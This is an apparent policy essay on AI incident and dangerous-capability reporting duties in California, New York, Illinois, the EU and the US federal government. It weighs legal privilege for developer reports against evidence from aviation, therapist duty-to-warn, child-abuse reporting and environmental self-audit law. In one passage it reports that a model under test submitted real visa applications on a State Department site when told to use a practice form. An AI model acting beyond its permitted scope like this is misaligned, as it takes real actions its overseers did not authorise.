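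The states start the reporting clock at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough. That standard could be adapted to capability findings, and OpenAI's testing of Astra shows roughly when the clock would start. A reasonable belief is stronger than "cannot rule out" but weaker than "meets the threshold," so the clock would probably have started at some point in the 25 days between OpenAI's two announcements, and OpenAI would have had to decide when.

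If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This is the closest the state laws come to a disclosure threshold. But the duty applies only after a critical safety incident, and no one has to warn the people in danger.

The laws also let each state recognise a future federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer can then comply with that rule instead. New York requires a copy of each report that a developer sends to the federal government, but California does not, so California might stop receiving incident reports directly if it recognised a federal rule.

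### The confidential summaries of internal risk

SB 53's second reporting channel matters more for dangerous-capability findings than incident reporting does. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from "internal use" of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. New York and Illinois impose the same duty, but New York's office must agree to any different schedule.

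If a developer concludes that its staff's use of an unreleased model creates a catastrophic risk, it must include this in its next summary, even if no incident has occurred.

The earlier example shows the limits of this duty. A developer learns in March that its model can help trained biologists alter a dangerous virus. The company might argue that the danger comes from outsiders using the model after release, or from someone stealing it, and not from "internal use", so it could leave the finding out. If it did include the finding, the state might not hear until June, and a summary would not have to contain the test results an expert would need to check the finding.

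A company could also avoid the problem by never assessing the risk. SB 53 partly addresses this. Large developers must publish a *frontier AI framework* that includes how they assess risks from internal use, and the attorney general can seek a fine if they don't follow it. But each company writes its own framework, so a company that promises thorough testing exposes itself to more penalties than one that promises little.

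### How secret a state report stays

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, so a journalist or competitor cannot get them by requesting them. New York's exemption refers to summaries under section 1421, although the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, but a lawyer seeking a summary might use it to argue that the exemption does not apply.

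An exemption lets an agency refuse a request but does not require it to keep the information secret. SB 53 comes closer to requiring secrecy for the summaries, because the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff "with a specific need to know" and guard against unauthorised access. The law has no matching provision for incident reports.

The 24-hour rule creates another gap, which may leave the most urgent reports with the least certain secrecy. The exemptions cover only reports that a developer submits to the bodies named in each law, so a developer that calls a county sheriff about an imminent danger would have to rely on whatever general protection the state gives to police records.

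The California Legislature had to justify the exemption because the state constitution protects public access to official records. It said that publishing the reports could endanger people or "compromise the response to an incident". Mediation secrecy is meant to encourage people to speak, whereas California requires developers to report and keeps the reports secret for safety. Safety is a much stronger reason to keep a report from the public than to keep it from a judge.

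None of the three laws bars anyone from subpoenaing a report or using it as evidence, and each preserves rights and remedies under other law. The New York and Illinois laws do not let a private person sue over a violation of the reporting law itself. Someone injured by a model could still sue the developer for negligence and ask for its incident report.

The state laws also don't limit how reports may be used, and the official who can penalise the developer may well read them. In Illinois, the attorney general receives every incident report directly and is the only person who can sue for fines under the Act. New York's office must consider passing reports to its attorney general. California's attorney general may forward incident reports, which implies access to them. The Uniform Mediation Act forbids a mediator to report to the person who will decide the case, whereas the state AI laws come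 close to requiring such reports. The only reassurance for developers is that the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Agencies may also share what they receive. Officials in California and Illinois can send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. New York's office can send incident reports and internal-use summaries to any other government body, and a forwarded report stays exempt from state records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel to other states.

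The California and Illinois laws do not expressly authorize forwarding the summaries. If California's emergency office read in one that a developer's unreleased model could disable water-treatment plants, it would have no clear authority under SB 53 to pass that warning to the federal agencies that protect such plants. None of the three laws sets out a procedure for warning the companies or people at risk.

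### The European Union's reports

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission learns from the notice that a powerful model exists, sometimes before release, but not what the developer's tests have found.

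Those results come later, in a *model report*. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to send the Commission's AI Office a model report on each such model by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report covers the risks the company assessed, the evaluations it ran and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It should include dangerous capabilities even if no incident has occurred. But a company generally doesn't have to send a report while only its own staff use the model.

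Serious incidents follow a separate track. Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers to report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Code turns "undue delay" into fixed periods:

- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure;
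- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm.

A company that has signed the Code must therefore report stolen weights to the EU within five days, but it need not report the same theft to California until someone is injured. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope may seem small but have often obstructed legislation.

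Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, and in particular to protect trade secrets, public and national security, and the conduct of investigations. Unlike a records exemption, this is a duty of confidentiality. But it does not affect the authorities' rights or obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, so an official who learns of a grave danger from a model report can alert others, as an Australian family mediator can when someone's life is at risk. Article 78 sets no level of danger at which a warning becomes compulsory, and it gives the developer no privilege in a lawsuit.

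### Federal demands and voluntary channels in the United States

The federal government began asking for incident reports in October 2026. Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test, told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, instead found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents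 during training.

A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, and the announcement concerned incidents, not capabilities. The announcement does reach further than the state laws in one respect, because the visa applications do not appear to meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. They injured nobody and involved no reported deception of Anthropic.

Testing agreements let the government see more directly what a model can do. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute has similar voluntary arrangements with developers, and late in 2024 the two institutes jointly tested one model from each company and published results. A government that tests a model itself does not have to wait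 for the developer to report, and it may find things the developer missed.

How secret those findings stay depends largely on the agreement. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, so the federal Freedom of Information Act applies to its records, with an exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A company could ask for stronger protection in a contract, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. But a developer can decline to renew a voluntary agreement, and, as in mediation, a contract cannot block a subpoena.

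Some companies also promise in their own safety frameworks to tell governments about dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind writes that if a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", then "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this will help make frontier AI safer (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025). Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy was firmer, committing the company to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the baseline level of protection.

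These clauses are the closest current practice comes to a reporting threshold based on capability. They may have some legal force, since California can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. A court could tell whether a company had broken a promise to notify, but it would struggle to decide whether the company had failed to "aim to share", particularly when the company itself judges whether a risk is unmitigated. The threat of fines therefore gives companies a reason to choose the weaker wording.

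### Which rules reach a finding with no incident

OpenAI's conclusion that Astra met the company's Critical threshold shows how these rules apply to a finding that involves no victim. No state's incident rule would have required OpenAI to report it. OpenAI would have had to mention it in an internal-use summary only if it had assessed a catastrophic risk from its own staff's use of the model, and even then possibly not for three months. The EU's model report would have covered the finding once OpenAI put Astra on the European market.

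The state laws have one other rule that applies even when no incident has occurred. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, so the details of a dangerous finding may never be published. California does not require the developer to give the state the unredacted report. In Illinois, an independent auditor will be able to read it from 2028, under confidentiality terms that the developer may impose. The auditor's task is to check compliance with the law, which does not include warning anyone about a dangerous finding.

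| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Secrecy | Who else may receive it | Covers a finding with no incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California incident report | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority within 24 hours | Exempt from records law | Legislature, governor, federal and state agencies | Only if a model deceives its developer |
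| New York incident report | Same | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services, or another suitable authority within 24 hours | Exempt, even after forwarding | Other government bodies | Same as California |
| Illinois incident report | Same | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general, or another suitable authority within 24 hours | Exempt from records law | Legislature, governor, federal and state agencies | Same as California |
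| State internal-use summaries | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another agreed or chosen schedule | The state's AI reporting office | Exempt, with restricted access | Other government bodies in New York; no express power in California or Illinois | Yes, if the risk comes from internal use |
| State transparency reports | Release of a new or substantially modified model | By release | The public | Developer may redact | Not applicable | Yes, but only at release |
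| EU serious-incident report | Serious incident | Two to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Article 78 duty | Other authorities, and anyone who needs a warning | No, apart from security breaches |
| EU model report | Putting a model on the market | By market release | AI Office | Article 78 duty | Same as above | Yes, but usually not during internal use |
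| CAISI and UK testing | Voluntary access to a model | None in law | The testing institute | Depends on the agreement and records law | Depends on the agreement | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Critical capability with unmitigated public risk | None | "Appropriate government authorities" | No statutory promise | Not specified | Yes, if the company judges that the test is met |

Every compulsory rule in the table that covers a finding on its own sets the time for reporting by a calendar date or a product release, not by when the developer makes the discovery.

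### How the rules have worked so far

Little information about reported incidents is public. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an annual summary of incident reports with names removed. New York must do the same from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California has yet to settle the law's main working details, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. The report calls the law a critical first step but says the state will need to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Its contributors bring several perspectives, and some have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or California's emergency office. The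 report is better evidence of what remains undecided than of whether developers are complying.

There is evidence that AI developers under-report incidents in Europe. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. The company also has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The Institute suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. It recommends interpreting the law more broadly and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily.

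OpenAI stayed silent about RubyGems even though Article 78 offers confidentiality, while Anthropic told the US government about the visa applications without a comparable statute to protect its report. Two cases prove little, and the companies faced different legal questions, but the cases suggest that a developer's decision to report can depend on factors other than confidentiality, including whether it thinks the law requires a report.

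## Deciding whether secrecy would bring more testing and reporting

If a report is privileged, someone the model later injures may be unable to prove what the developer knew, and people in danger may learn of it later. A promise of secrecy is worth these harms only if it leads to tests and reports that would not otherwise exist. Economic theory suggests when that might happen, and evidence from aviation, therapy, child protection and environmental law gives some idea of whether it does.

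### Why compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

A company that must publish whatever it finds has less reason to test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) worked out this argument for consumer products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, each firm sells a product that may cause harm, and the firm can pay to find out how much. Buyers know the average risk across all products but not the risk of any particular one.

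If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that learns its product is unusually safe announces this and sells more, while a firm that learns its product is unusually dangerous says nothing. Buyers become warier of silent firms, but they cannot treat silence as proof of danger, because some of those firms never ran a test. If disclosure is compulsory, fewer firms test, because testing is worth less to them. They can no longer hide a bad result, and buyers no longer suspect untested firms of hiding one.

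Either rule can turn out better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers everything the firms know, but firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary. The advantage of voluntary disclosure comes entirely from extra good news, because the additional firms that test and find danger keep quiet. A government worried about AI needs the bad news, so the model does not support letting developers stay silent. The narrower point that firms test less when they expect bad results to hurt them still applies to AI. A confidential report is meant to get the bad news to an authority while reducing the harm to the firm, an arrangement that Polinsky and Shavell do not consider.

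Their result also assumes that firms are free not to test and that the state can, at least sometimes, tell whether a firm is hiding information. In the basic version, firms pay nothing for the harm they cause. The result is the same under a negligence rule, because firms in the model take proper care and so never have to pay. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product does, compulsory disclosure makes no difference, because buyers expect full compensation and so stop caring about the risk. That reasoning fails for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people or costs more than the developer owns.

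### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to run a thorough test of its new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The figures are invented. The test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of producing a bad finding. Discovering the problem early is worth $50 million to the developer, because it can improve its safeguards before launch instead of withdrawing the product afterwards. The law requires the developer to report a bad finding. If someone uses the report against the developer, in a lawsuit or to justify new restrictions, the developer loses $60 million.

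If there is an 80% chance of that, reporting costs the developer $48 million on average, so a bad finding is worth only $2 million to it. A 10% chance of gaining $2 million is worth $200,000, less than the price of the test. The developer would lose $1.8 million on average by testing, so it doesn't test.

Now suppose legal protection cuts the chance to 20%. Reporting costs $12 million on average, a bad finding is worth $38 million, and testing gains the developer $1.8 million. In general, the average gain from testing is

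*p*(*B* − *qL*) − *c*,

where *p* is the chance of a bad finding, *B* the value of early discovery, *q* the chance that someone uses the report against the developer, *L* the loss if they do, and *c* the cost of the test.

With these figures, the developer breaks even when *q* is 50%. Protection that lowers *q* from 80% to 60% brings no extra testing, because the developer still expects to lose money. Protection that lowers it from 40% to 20% brings none either, because the developer would have tested anyway. In both cases, injured people lose evidence and the public gets no extra testing in return.

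The example assumes that the developer obeys the duty to report. But once it has a bad finding, it has already paid for the test, and it could improve the safeguards quietly and keep the full $50 million. Reporting would cost it $48 million on average without protection and $12 million with protection. A developer that cared only about money would stay silent unless it expected concealment to cost more than reporting. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not be enough, even if the state were certain to find out. Protection lowers the penalty needed to make developers report, but a penalty is still necessary.

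The chance that a hidden finding will be discovered also matters. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count whistleblower protections and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators among the main ways to make AI development more transparent. Both would make discovery more likely.

### Requiring developers to test

A legislature could require the test. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, compulsory disclosure would no longer discourage testing, because firms could not avoid bad news by choosing not to test. Real testing duties are much narrower. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one or for how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

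An AI developer has even more room to comply without learning much, because the result of a capability test depends on how hard the testers try. They can give the model better tools, more computing time and expert guidance, or they can ask it a few questions and stop. Suppose a shallow test costs $200,000, satisfies the law and has a 1% chance of revealing the problem. The other figures stay the same. The developer's average gain or loss is then:

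| Chance that someone uses the report against the developer | Thorough test | Shallow test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −$1.8 million | −$0.18 million |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | +$1.8 million | +$0.18 million |

A developer that has to run some test chooses the shallow one at 80%, because it loses less that way, and the thorough one at 20%. So when testing is compulsory, protection can still affect how well the developer tests.

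*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) analyses a similar problem in pollution control, where regulators want firms both to check for violations and to prevent them. One answer is to penalise a firm less if it looked hard for problems, but the regulator then has to judge how hard it looked. A government institute that can test AI models itself is better placed to judge this than an office that only reads reports.

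### Whether privilege makes people more candid in mediation

Mediation offers very little evidence on whether secrecy leads people to disclose more. The case for the mediation privilege rests mainly on mediators' experience and lawmakers' beliefs. No well-known study measures how much more people admit when a privilege protects them.

Such a study would be hard. A researcher who recorded the sessions would break the secrecy whose effect they wanted to measure, and nobody can count the admissions that people decide not to make. Comparing settlement rates before and after a state adopts the Uniform Mediation Act would be easier, but the results would be hard to interpret because people settle for many reasons, some may not know what the law protects, and the ordinary rules of evidence already keep many settlement offers out of court. People do mediate in states whose exceptions are much wider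 than California's, so near-absolute secrecy is probably not essential, but this doesn't show how much secrecy is needed.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has the best-known system of confidential safety reports, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds it, but NASA runs it. The FAA started its own version in 1975 and brought in NASA the following year because pilots were unlikely to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences.

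Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude. She sends NASA a report, and an analyst may phone her for details. NASA then sends back the part of the form with her name on it and removes anything else that could identify her. If a court later demanded to know who wrote the report, NASA would have no record of it. If the report reveals a wider hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA can alert the people able to fix it.

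The pilot also gets limited immunity. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using her report to penalise her. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if she reported the mistake within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent and did not show that she was unfit to fly, and she had no violation in the previous five years.

Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with names attached, and the FAA receives both. Investigators with legal powers therefore handle the most serious events. Mediation confidentiality similarly excludes the most serious threats.

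NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and has more recently received around 100,000 a year. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes on these terms. It is much weaker evidence of the effect of secrecy alone, because pilots also gain immunity, filing has become easier, and there is no similar group of American pilots without the system to compare them with. The count also leaves out pilots who made a mistake and kept quiet.

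In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) propose a voluntary reporting hub for AI based partly on this system. It would take reports of dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, at an estimated cost of $10 million to $25 million a year. They would probably house it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which, like NASA, has no enforcement role in the field. Reporters could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and those who shared their reports with other contributors could see more of the hub's data in return.

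But the staff could also pass reports to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court. The proposal adds only that "steps should be taken to minimize retribution" against organisations that came forward voluntarily. Pilots have a much firmer promise in a regulation that binds the enforcement agency.

### Therapists who must warn a victim

In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had him detained, but a superior decided to release him, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar later killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist who determines that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Most states then adopted some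 version of the rule.

Critics predicted that the duty to warn would make people less safe, because patients might hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and therapists might turn dangerous patients away. Edwards (2014) estimated in *Doing Their Duty* that laws requiring a warning raised the homicide rate by about 5%, or 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people.

In *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, an earlier version of the study, Edwards (2011) compared each state's homicide rate before and after its law changed, using data from 1981 to 2003. He allowed for nationwide changes, each state's own trend and factors such as unemployment and drug use. When he left out killings by strangers, the estimated effect was about seven percentage points larger. That fits the theory, because the duty usually applies only if the therapist can identify the intended victim. He found no consistent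 link between the laws and car theft, larceny, robbery or manslaughter, so a general rise in crime is a less likely explanation.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Edwards had only state-level data, so he could not observe whether individual patients hid violent thoughts. He cites surveys of therapists. In 1978, 25% reported that patients were more reluctant to discuss violence, and in a 1993 survey, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. He points out that therapists had a motive to exaggerate because the duty exposed them to lawsuits.

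The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share is similar, killings by this group would have to increase by about half to raise all homicides by 5%. Edwards responds that the affected group is larger because the laws also deter some people from ever entering treatment. That is possible, but nobody has counted those people.

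Edwards found no significant effect on homicides from laws that permit therapists to warn without requiring it. He concludes that moving from a mandatory duty to a discretionary one, or to none, should reduce homicides. His data support this less firmly than he suggests. He lists ten states and the District of Columbia as having discretionary rules, but only six of these eleven adopted them during the period he studied. His estimate of the rules' effect is so imprecise that he could easily have missed a harmful one.

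*Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013) linked the laws to about 9% more suicides among teenagers but found no effect among adults. This is consistent with the idea that the duty to warn damages treatment, but it isn't fully independent of the earlier study, because both come from the same researcher and rely on the same changes in the law.

California has since softened its rule. *No duty to warn in California* (2014) explains that since 2013 the duty has been only to protect the victim. A therapist who warns the victim and the police is immune from liability. If a warning could make the patient more dangerous, the therapist may protect the victim in another way instead.

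For AI, this research is most relevant to the disclosure threshold. A developer that knows the receiving body must pass on the most serious findings is like a patient who knows the therapist may have to call the police. If Edwards is right, a compulsory warning can cause more deaths than it prevents by reducing what people reveal. However, a legislature can require developers to test and report, whereas patients can usually avoid therapy.

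### Child-abuse reporting laws

The effect of a compulsory reporting law seems to depend heavily on who has to report. In 2009, Western Australia began requiring doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report suspected child sexual abuse. In a 2016 study, Ben Mathews and colleagues compared the three years before the law with the four years after it. Reports from these professions rose from about 660 a year to about 2,450, and cases that investigators confirmed rose from about 160 a year to about 330.

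The law therefore appears to have exposed abuse that would otherwise have stayed hidden. It also produced roughly eleven extra reports for each extra confirmed case, which adds work for any office that has to read them. The study covers one state and has no comparison group, so training and publicity may explain some of the rise.

A change in Maryland law had the opposite effect. Fred Berlin and colleagues reported in 1991 on a clinic at Johns Hopkins University that treated people with sexual disorders. Before Maryland required psychiatrists to report what such patients told them, patients disclosed sexual abuse of children during treatment about 21 times a year. Afterwards the number fell to zero. About seven abusers a year unknown to the authorities had been seeking treatment voluntarily, and that number also fell to zero. The clinic did not identify any more abused children than before.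 These are small numbers from a single clinic, but the change was abrupt.

The Western Australian law required people to report on others, and a teacher who reports a suspicion about a pupil's parent usually has little to lose. The Maryland law required a report when a patient confessed to abuse, so the patient had a great deal to lose by confessing. An AI developer has expertise, like the teacher, but it would be reporting on its own product and so, like the patient, could be harmed by the report. It could also avoid having anything to report by not testing, much as an abuser could by staying away from the clinic.

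### Companies that audit themselves

Environmental law is the closest comparison, because companies look for problems in their own operations and then decide whether to tell a regulator. By the late 1990s more than 20 American states had passed laws to encourage companies to look for and disclose problems. Some created an *audit privilege*, which keeps a company's internal environmental audit out of legal proceedings. Some offered *immunity*, which waives penalties for violations that a company finds and reports, and many did both. Some states without such laws adopted policies of leniency toward companies that audited themselves.

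The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers and their staff, surveyed 988 factories in more than 30 states to find out whether these measures worked. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, report the results:

| Factories in states with | Audited themselves four years earlier | Audited themselves at the time of the survey | Had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit (of those auditing) |
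|---|---|---|---|
| An audit privilege and immunity law | 74% | 78% | 28% |
| An audit policy only | 76% | 82% | 29% |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | 29% |

None of the differences in auditing between the three groups was statistically significant. In states with an audit law, 62% of the factories that knew about it said it had not affected their audit programme, and another 27% said the effect was minor.

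The survey has several weaknesses. Only 41% of the factories approached took part, and all of them held major pollution permits, so smaller companies may behave differently. The questions covered how many audits a factory ran, not how thorough they were. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for the survey but did not write the questions or the report. The agency had long opposed audit privilege laws, and Stoner and Miller worked for it.

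Some factories did cite fear of exposure. In states with an audit law, 47% of the factories that did not audit said a very important reason was that regulators might obtain the results and use them in a lawsuit or enforcement action, compared with 36% in states with only a policy. The laws evidently had not reassured everyone, although factories that distrusted regulators may have been more common in the states that passed them.

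Among factories that did audit, 90% said that a very important reason was to find and correct violations before an inspector found them. The EPA used this motive in 1996, when it wrote to 22 steel mills in the Midwest, offering lower penalties if they audited themselves and warning that inspections would start the following year. Twelve mills disclosed violations. There was no comparison group, but unlike the state privilege laws, the offer combined leniency with a credible threat of inspection.

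In 2008, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reached a similar conclusion with better data: facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or had singled them out for closer attention. Other research on the same federal policy found no such link, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

That policy reduces penalties for companies that promptly disclose and correct violations. According to EPA, a company has 21 days to report once it has reason to believe that a violation may have occurred. The policy does not cover repeat violations or those that cause serious harm or an imminent and substantial danger. More than 10,000 organisations have used it since 1995, at nearly 28,000 facilities, according to the National Law Review. But about 55% of the violations fell under a law that mainly requires companies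 to tell the authorities which chemicals they store and release, so a large number of reports can consist mostly of missing paperwork.

Companies that came forward seemed to deserve some leniency. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted inspections away from them.

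The strongest evidence for privilege comes from *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008), which tracked toxic emissions from 93 industries in all 50 states between 1989 and 2003. After a state adopted an audit privilege, emissions fell by about 8% to 16%, depending on the statistical model. Complete immunity raised emissions by about 5% to 12%. The paper's explanation is that both protections encourage companies to look for problems, but a company that expects no penalty also has less reason to prevent them. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), again found that privilege tended to reduce pollution.

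Their results are hard to reconcile with the survey. If privilege reduces pollution by encouraging audits, states with privilege should have had more audits. Perhaps audits became more thorough instead of more common, which the survey would not have measured, or perhaps emissions fell for another reason. Guerrero and Innes also had few states in which to separate the two protections, because 20 of the 22 states with immunity also had privilege. In a state with both, the two estimated effects add up to a reduction of only about 4%.

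Even so, the distinction between privilege and immunity is useful for AI. Privilege keeps a developer's report out of court, but the developer still has to pay damages if its model hurts someone and the victim can prove the case with other evidence. Complete immunity would remove that liability, giving the developer less reason to make the model safe. The evidence for keeping the two separate is limited, but the economic reasoning is strong.

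### From thousands of reporters to a handful of developers

Most of this evidence comes from fields with thousands of potential reporters, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. NASA can protect a pilot by removing her name because thousands of others might have made the same mistake. But a report that an unreleased model can break into hardened browsers might fit only two or three companies, and anyone who follows the industry could guess which. The receiving body would also have to keep a record of who had reported, because it would need to keep talking to the developer as tests continued. Since anonymity would seldom be possible, developers would have to rely on legal limits on how a report could be used.

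Averages are also less informative when there are only a few developers. If a new protection makes pilots 10% more likely to report, NASA can expect thousands of extra reports. Among five developers, the same protection might change no company's behaviour or only one's, and that company might have the most dangerous model.

The large developers probably resemble the factories in the legislatures' survey, most of which audited themselves regardless of the law. AI companies already test for dangerous capabilities because their own safety rules require it, customers and governments expect it, and they want to know what they have built. Secrecy is therefore unlikely to determine whether they test. It is more likely to affect how thoroughly they test, what they write down, and how soon and fully they tell the government. None of the studies measures those things well.

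AI developers also differ from factories in a way that weakens the case for relying on secrecy alone. Factories audited themselves partly because an inspector might find the violation first. An authority without access to an unreleased model poses no such threat. Giving government testers that access would make concealment riskier and give developers a reason to report that does not depend on their trust in the promise of secrecy.

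Trust may also break down faster in a small industry. A pilot may never hear that NASA mishandled a stranger's report. But if an agency leaked one developer's report or used it to restrict a model, every other developer would probably know within a day, and their lawyers would advise them against reporting. The restrictions on Fable 5 in June 2026, which followed a report by another company's researchers, became public almost at once.

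On balance, the evidence supports a limited privilege combined with a duty to test and a real penalty for concealment. It gives much less support to secrecy as strict as California's mediation rule, and it weighs against complete immunity. Nobody can predict how much testing a privilege would bring, so a legislature could enact it for a fixed period and require developers to log every dangerous-capability test they run, including the staff time and computing power used. Officials could then compare the logs from before and after the change and let the privilege lapse if testing had not become more thorough.

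## Defining what is protected, and from whom

A legislature that gives developers' reports a limited privilege has to decide what the privilege covers, who can waive it and whom it keeps out. Mediation law helps with the first two questions. American cybersecurity law is more useful for the third, because Congress has already had to protect companies that tell the government about dangerous weaknesses.

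### Three federal precedents

The oldest is the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which dates from 2002. A company that runs a power grid, for example, can tell the federal government about the grid's weak points. Under section 673 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (2024), nobody may use that submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, as long as the company acted in good faith.

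The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as details of a software flaw or a method of attack, and limits what officials may do with that information. A report about a particular flaw that a model found would probably qualify, but a report that the model can help biologists alter a virus would not.

Both schemes are voluntary. Under the definition in the U.S. Code, the infrastructure programme excludes anything an agency has used its legal powers to demand, so it could not cover a compulsory AI report. A third law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, is a closer fit for AI reporting. It requires infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and keeps those reports out of evidence. There is little experience of the law because its reporting duty depends on a detailed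 rule that the government was still writing in July 2026, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

The 2015 Act may not last much longer. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, when the federal government shut down, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, whose past practices he considers a threat to free speech.

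Computer Weekly reported that the 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on how much data companies shared. But the lapse was brief, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the law. If an AI privilege is enacted on trial for a fixed period, the statute needs to make clear to developers that a report made in November will still be privileged if the law expires in December.

### Protecting the report but not the facts

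The mediation privilege covers statements but not the facts behind them. Section 4(c) of the Uniform Mediation Act has the wording to borrow, under which evidence does not become protected "solely by reason of its disclosure or use in a mediation". In the Maine Legislature's text, the drafters add that the privilege has no equivalent of the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, which keeps out evidence the police found through an illegal search.

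Under this rule, an AI developer cannot hide a test result by reporting it. Suppose a hospital sues the developer after criminals use its model to attack the hospital's computers. The hospital can demand the test logs and the engineers' internal messages, and it can question the engineers about what they saw the model do. It cannot demand the report or ask what they told the receiving body. The hospital can still prove what the developer knew and when, although the report would have saved it months of work.

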